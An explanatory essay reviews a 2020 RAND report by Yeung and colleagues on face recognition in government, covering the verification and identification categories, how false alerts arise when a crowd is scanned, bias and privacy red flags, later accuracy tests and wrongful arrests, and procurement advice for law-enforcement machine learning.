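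Genevieve Smith, who researches responsible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to calling fairness research ideological. She argues that the researchers are measuring faults in a product and that the label is itself a political position. In one study, she and her colleagues found that ChatGPT's responses to varieties of English such as Indian and African American English showed poorer comprehension and more condescension than its responses to standard American and British English. In another study, 16 percent of AI-generated pictures of financial analysts included women, who hold 43.9 percent of those jobs in the United States.

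Smith is right that these are measurable errors, and a government that wants accurate AI has good reason to keep looking for them. But measurement doesn't settle every case. A developer could make the share of women among pictured analysts match the workforce, which would be accurate, or aim for half so as not to discourage girls from the profession, which is a social goal. Osoba and Welser had already pointed out that any remedy for bias would hold algorithms to some set of social values, which somebody would have to choose.

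## Face recognition and other government uses of machine learning

After the 2018 essay on deliberate bias, Yeung turned to the everyday risks of face recognition, which governments were already buying. In *Face Recognition Technologies* (2020), Yeung, Balebako and colleagues asked how officials could use the technology while protecting privacy, and what they could do when its errors affect some groups more than others.

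Yeung wrote the report with Rebecca Balebako, an information scientist who had left RAND to work on privacy at Google; Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez Gaviria, who studied AI governance at Arizona State University; and Michael Chaykowsky, a technical analyst at RAND. It was published in May 2020 by the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND operates under contract to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agencies check travelers at airports and borders. DHS paid for the report indirectly but did not commission it, according to Biometric Update's *Protecting privacy, preventing bias in facial recognition essential, RAND study says*. Although the team wrote mainly for DHS, it probably had more freedom to choose its questions than the team behind the Air Force survey.

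### Verification and identification

A face recognition program converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers. Its developers train it on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the program scores how similar their lists are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold finds more true matches but also more false ones.

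Yeung and their co-authors classified face recognition systems by two criteria, one of which is the number of stored images used. Verification compares one face image with one stored image to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares one or more face images with many stored images to find out who someone is. The team classed "social media identity verification" as identification, despite its name, because it checks a face against multiple images.

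A false positive is a reported match between images of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. At a passport gate, a false positive lets an impostor use somebody else's passport. An honest traveler there risks only a false negative, which usually means waiting for an officer. Under a surveillance camera, a false positive can lead the police to stop an honest traveler they mistake for a wanted person.

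Identification also gives the program more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. An impostor at a passport gate gets one comparison, and so has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. If the police instead compare a stranger's photograph with 100,000 stored faces, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63 percent. With a million stored faces, a false match is almost certain.

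The other question is whether the person consented. Together, the two questions make a grid with four cells:

| | Verification | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| With consent | Passport check at a border: highest accuracy, lowest privacy risk | Visa screening: medium accuracy, low privacy risk |
| Without consent | Detainee identification: medium accuracy, high privacy risk | Airport surveillance of a crowd: lowest accuracy, high privacy risk |

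Detainee identification is the hardest to classify. It is verification if officers compare the detainee with a single photograph on file under the name the detainee gave, and identification if they search a whole database because they have no name.

Yeung and colleagues found that face recognition systems used with consent are more accurate, but consent itself probably isn't the reason. People who agree to be photographed usually face the camera in good light, and the police can take an equally clear picture of a detainee without consent. In Nautilus' *Human super recognizers see faces better than AI*, a researcher named Dunn doesn't mention consent but similarly says that AI is very good at border gates, where the images are clear, and does badly with blurred pictures and changeable outdoor light. Consent can also be weak protection for privacy, since a visa applicant can refuse only by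 giving up the trip.

The grid also puts a detective who searches for one suspect in the same cell as a camera that scans everyone in a station. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, treats these as separate practices in *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024). That seems right, because the camera's operator has no reason to suspect most of the people it scans.

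### Searching a crowd

When face recognition software scans a crowd for people on a watch list, it produces many false alerts even if it is good, because few of the people scanned are on the list. Suppose that 10,000 people pass an airport camera and five of them are on the list. The program detects 90 percent of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. On average, it produces 4.5 correct alerts (5 × 0.9) and about ten false ones (9,995 × 0.001). More than two-thirds of its alerts would be wrong, even though it correctly clears 99.9 percent of the people who are not on the list.

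If the same crowd included 500 listed people, the program would produce 450 correct alerts and still only about ten false ones. So a test on a sample with many listed people is a poor guide to how far officers should trust an alert at a real airport.

Now suppose 2,000 of the innocent travelers belong to a group whose false-positive rate is twice as high, at 0.2 percent. They can expect about four false alerts, and the other 8,000 or so can expect about eight. The group makes up a fifth of the crowd but receives a third of the false alerts. On average, each member's risk is only 1 in 500 per trip, but the police may stop the same few people repeatedly, because a commuter who looks like someone on the list will look like them on every trip.

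The operator could raise the threshold. If that cut both false-positive rates by four-fifths and lowered detection to 70 percent, the program would produce 3.5 correct alerts and about 2.4 false ones. Most alerts would be correct, but members of the group would still account for a third of the false ones. A separate threshold for the group might remove the disparity, but the operator would have to know or guess which group each passerby belonged to.

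### The red flags and recommendations

Yeung and colleagues drew five "red flags" from their case studies for officials considering a system. One is a complex system that uses personal information for an unexpected or secondary purpose, such as letting police search visa photographs. Another is taking people's images without their consent. Two more are the lack of an accessible way to correct a mistaken match and poor training data that perpetuates human bias. The last is human interpretation of the results, because reviewers can introduce their own bias and may need the agency to store more full-face images or video.

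This last warning is the most surprising, since human review is a common safeguard against software errors. Such review may help when the reviewers are unusually good with faces. Dunn says that these "super-recognizers" do especially well with the poor images on which AI fails. But few officers are likely to have that ability, and an officer who has just received an alert may expect to see a match.

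Some of Yeung's RAND colleagues later took a more favorable view of software in another field, recommending that the US military consider using machine learning to help make personnel decisions (Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues, 2023, *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense Through Fairness*). They argued that leaving decisions to humans alone isn't preferable, because an organization can audit an algorithm and constrain it to fit the organization's fairness priorities. The same argument applies to face recognition only if agencies record their searches and what happened afterward.

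RAND summarizes the 2020 recommendations in three points. Agencies should protect facial data gathered in public, reduce how much of it is available and limit who has access to it. They should check whether the size and makeup of the training data, or of the set of faces they are searching for, could skew the results. They should also design watch lists that avoid bias and choose thresholds that keep false positives at an acceptable rate.

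The third recommendation doesn't specify an acceptable rate. In a report on law enforcement, NAIAC (2024), a committee that advised the US government on AI, suggested considering how badly an error would hurt someone, how sensitive the information is, and how accurate and costly the investigation would be without AI. Under that approach, an alert that leads an officer to look again could have a lower threshold than one that leads to an arrest. NAIAC also noted that machine-learning systems often improve with use. Police shouldn't count on this, because a false arrest won't improve a program unless somebody reports the error and the developer retrains it.

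None of the three recommendations provides a way to correct mistakes, even though the lack of one is among the red flags. This gap is significant because no threshold will eliminate false positives in a large crowd.

### Whether accuracy costs privacy

One of the report's main findings is that "every system requires a trade-off between accuracy and privacy." If so, one would expect the more accurate uses to pose more risk to privacy, but Yeung and colleagues rank passport checks as both the most accurate use and the least risky for privacy, and crowd surveillance as poor on both counts.

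Both claims can be true if the ranking compares different tasks and the trade-off concerns changes to a single system. Passport checks are easier and less intrusive than crowd surveillance because the traveler cooperates and the program needs only one stored image. But to make crowd surveillance more accurate, an airport might install sharper cameras, store several photographs of each listed person and train the program on more faces, all of which require more personal information.

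The trade-off between accuracy and privacy does not apply to "every system." Better lighting at a passport gate can improve accuracy even if the gate deletes each picture after the comparison, and a better algorithm may find more true matches in the same photographs. The trade-off is harder to avoid when an agency checks for bias. To find out whether one group receives more false alerts than another, the agency needs to know who belongs to each group and which alerts were wrong. It therefore has to keep information about innocent people, at least for a test, although the report advises agencies to reduce such data.

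More seriously, officials might conclude from the grid that better software would make crowd surveillance safe. Yeung and colleagues define privacy as a person's ability to control information about themselves. By that definition, accurate surveillance can be worse for privacy than inaccurate surveillance. Police can't reliably follow anyone across a city with cameras that recognize only half of the people who pass. More accurate cameras would lead police to stop fewer innocent people by mistake, but could also let them list nearly everyone who attended a protest.

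The team called the project exploratory. They reviewed earlier literature and examined cases but did not measure any system's accuracy. They suggested that future researchers review the accuracy of existing systems and survey people's expectations of privacy. The grid is therefore a reasonable first guide to which proposals need the most scrutiny, but an agency would need test results before choosing a product.

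### Later tests and wrongful arrests

NIST had already tested algorithms from about 100 developers. Patrick Grother, one of the researchers, said they had found differences between demographic groups in most of them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Research shows AI is often biased* (2021). The advocacy site Privacy SOS reports that the algorithms generally did worse on women and people of color. NIST tested both verification and identification, so the problem extended beyond crowd surveillance. Grother also cautioned against generalizing across algorithms, so a buyer should ask for results on the exact product.

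More recent figures support the report's high ranking of passport checks. DHS found that fully operational systems, such as identity checks at ports of entry, worked more than 99 percent of the time on average, according to ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*. At exactly 99 percent, a port with 10,000 travelers a day would have 100 failures. The department reviewed eight uses, drawing on its own tests, operational records and outside test results, and compared demographic groups "where possible," according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. The average is good evidence that the checks usually work, but one group could still have a failure rate several times that of the rest.

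In *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by TSA* (2025), staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, examined how the Transportation Security Administration uses face recognition to establish air travelers' identities. They analyzed the risks to privacy and civil liberties and recommended improvements to the program.

The worst documented harm has come from using face recognition to identify people. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault he had not committed after face recognition matched him to the suspect. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been tied to mistaken matches, and most of the people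 arrested were Black.

Nine is a minimum, because people can't challenge a match they don't know about. A federal report on biometrics in law enforcement raised the issue of face recognition often being used without people's explicit knowledge or consent, according to Biometric Update's *Federal joint agency report on law enforcement use of biometrics released*. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of searches. The known cases show that police have acted on false matches and that correcting one can take years.

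The drugstore chain Rite Aid's face recognition system is an example closer to the airport camera. The Federation of American Scientists reports that from 2012 to 2020, the system flagged customers as shoplifters because of bad matches, disproportionately in nonwhite neighborhoods. Staff confronted customers, sometimes told them to leave, and searched some of them, including an 11-year-old girl. At least two of Yeung's red flags seem to apply, because staff had to interpret the alerts and a customer they had just thrown out had no easy way to correct the mistake.

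These systems could be unfair even if they were equally accurate for everyone. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says the best systems have very low overall error rates under ideal conditions, but higher rates for some populations. It also warns that closer surveillance of some communities could contribute to the kind of feedback loop that Osoba and Welser simulated in 2017.

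Police databases can have a similar effect. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 200,000 belong to a minority. The police database contains photographs of 100,000 residents, half of them from the minority because the police have arrested its members more often. Even if the program is equally accurate for everyone, half of the false matches will be to members of the minority, who make up a fifth of the population. A member of the minority is therefore four times as likely as another resident to be falsely matched. If the program's error rate is also twice as high for the minority, a member is eight times as likely to be falsely matched.

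The report defines bias as the inaccurate representation of a group, a definition that fits the higher error rate better than the lopsided database. Yeung and colleagues partly addressed the database problem by advising agencies to examine the size and makeup of the sets of faces they search. A larger database also makes human review harder. If the culprit isn't in it, the program may find an innocent person who looks very similar, and the resemblance will probably convince an officer too.

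The team also found that no unified set of rules governed the technology. Five years later, different RAND researchers examined the regulation of police use in particular in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (Peterson, Jackson and colleagues, 2025).

### Buying machine learning for law enforcement

In 2021 Yeung, Inez Khan, Nidhi Kalra and Osonde Osoba moved from face recognition to machine learning in law enforcement generally. They divided a government purchase into five steps: planning; soliciting and selecting bids; development; delivery; and deployment, which includes maintenance. They argued that bias enters the system during development and deployment, but that decisions at the other three steps affect how much enters, so an agency can't leave the problem to the developer.

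For example, an agency buying an airport camera might ask only for high overall accuracy. The developer would then have little reason to spend money reducing errors for a small group, even if that group's false-positive rate was twice as high as other people's. If the contract instead set a maximum false-positive rate for each group, the developer would have to test the camera on each group before delivery. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, and may have to pay extra for changes afterward.

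Yeung and their co-authors recommended that DHS set standards for measuring bias in law enforcement, train staff in AI and account for all the costs of biased outcomes. Counting all those costs could change which bid wins. Suppose one system costs $1 million and produces ten false alerts a day, while another costs $1.3 million and produces two. If each false alert costs $200 in officers' time and travelers' losses, the first system's total cost is $1.73 million in its first year and the second's is about $1.45 million. An agency that ignored the travelers' losses might well choose the first. But some harms, such as 17 months in jail, are hard to price.

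Other proposals included impact assessments, labels certifying machine-learning resources, and "red-teaming," in which testers continually try to make a system fail. It could also help against the deliberate manipulation that Yeung had warned about in 2018. The team also wanted agencies to track performance after deployment and report it separately for each group. Comparing groups takes a lot of data when errors are rare. Among 1,000 innocent members of a group, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces one false alert on average and a rate of 0.2 percent produces two, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 50,000, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, which would be a clear difference.

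The five steps are a proposed framework and do not show that agencies following them buy fairer systems. They work best when an agency makes a formal purchase. A detective who pastes case notes into a general-purpose chatbot may bypass the whole process, and an agency that bought its system years ago has missed the early steps.

Advice from 2026 covers more of these situations. A task force chaired by a former chief justice of Texas prepared the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) for police, courts, corrections and community organizations. The task force included technologists, police executives, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. The Council's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* includes a procurement guide and a section on continued monitoring, much as Yeung's team had advised. It also has separate sections on systems already in use and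 on general-purpose AI tools.
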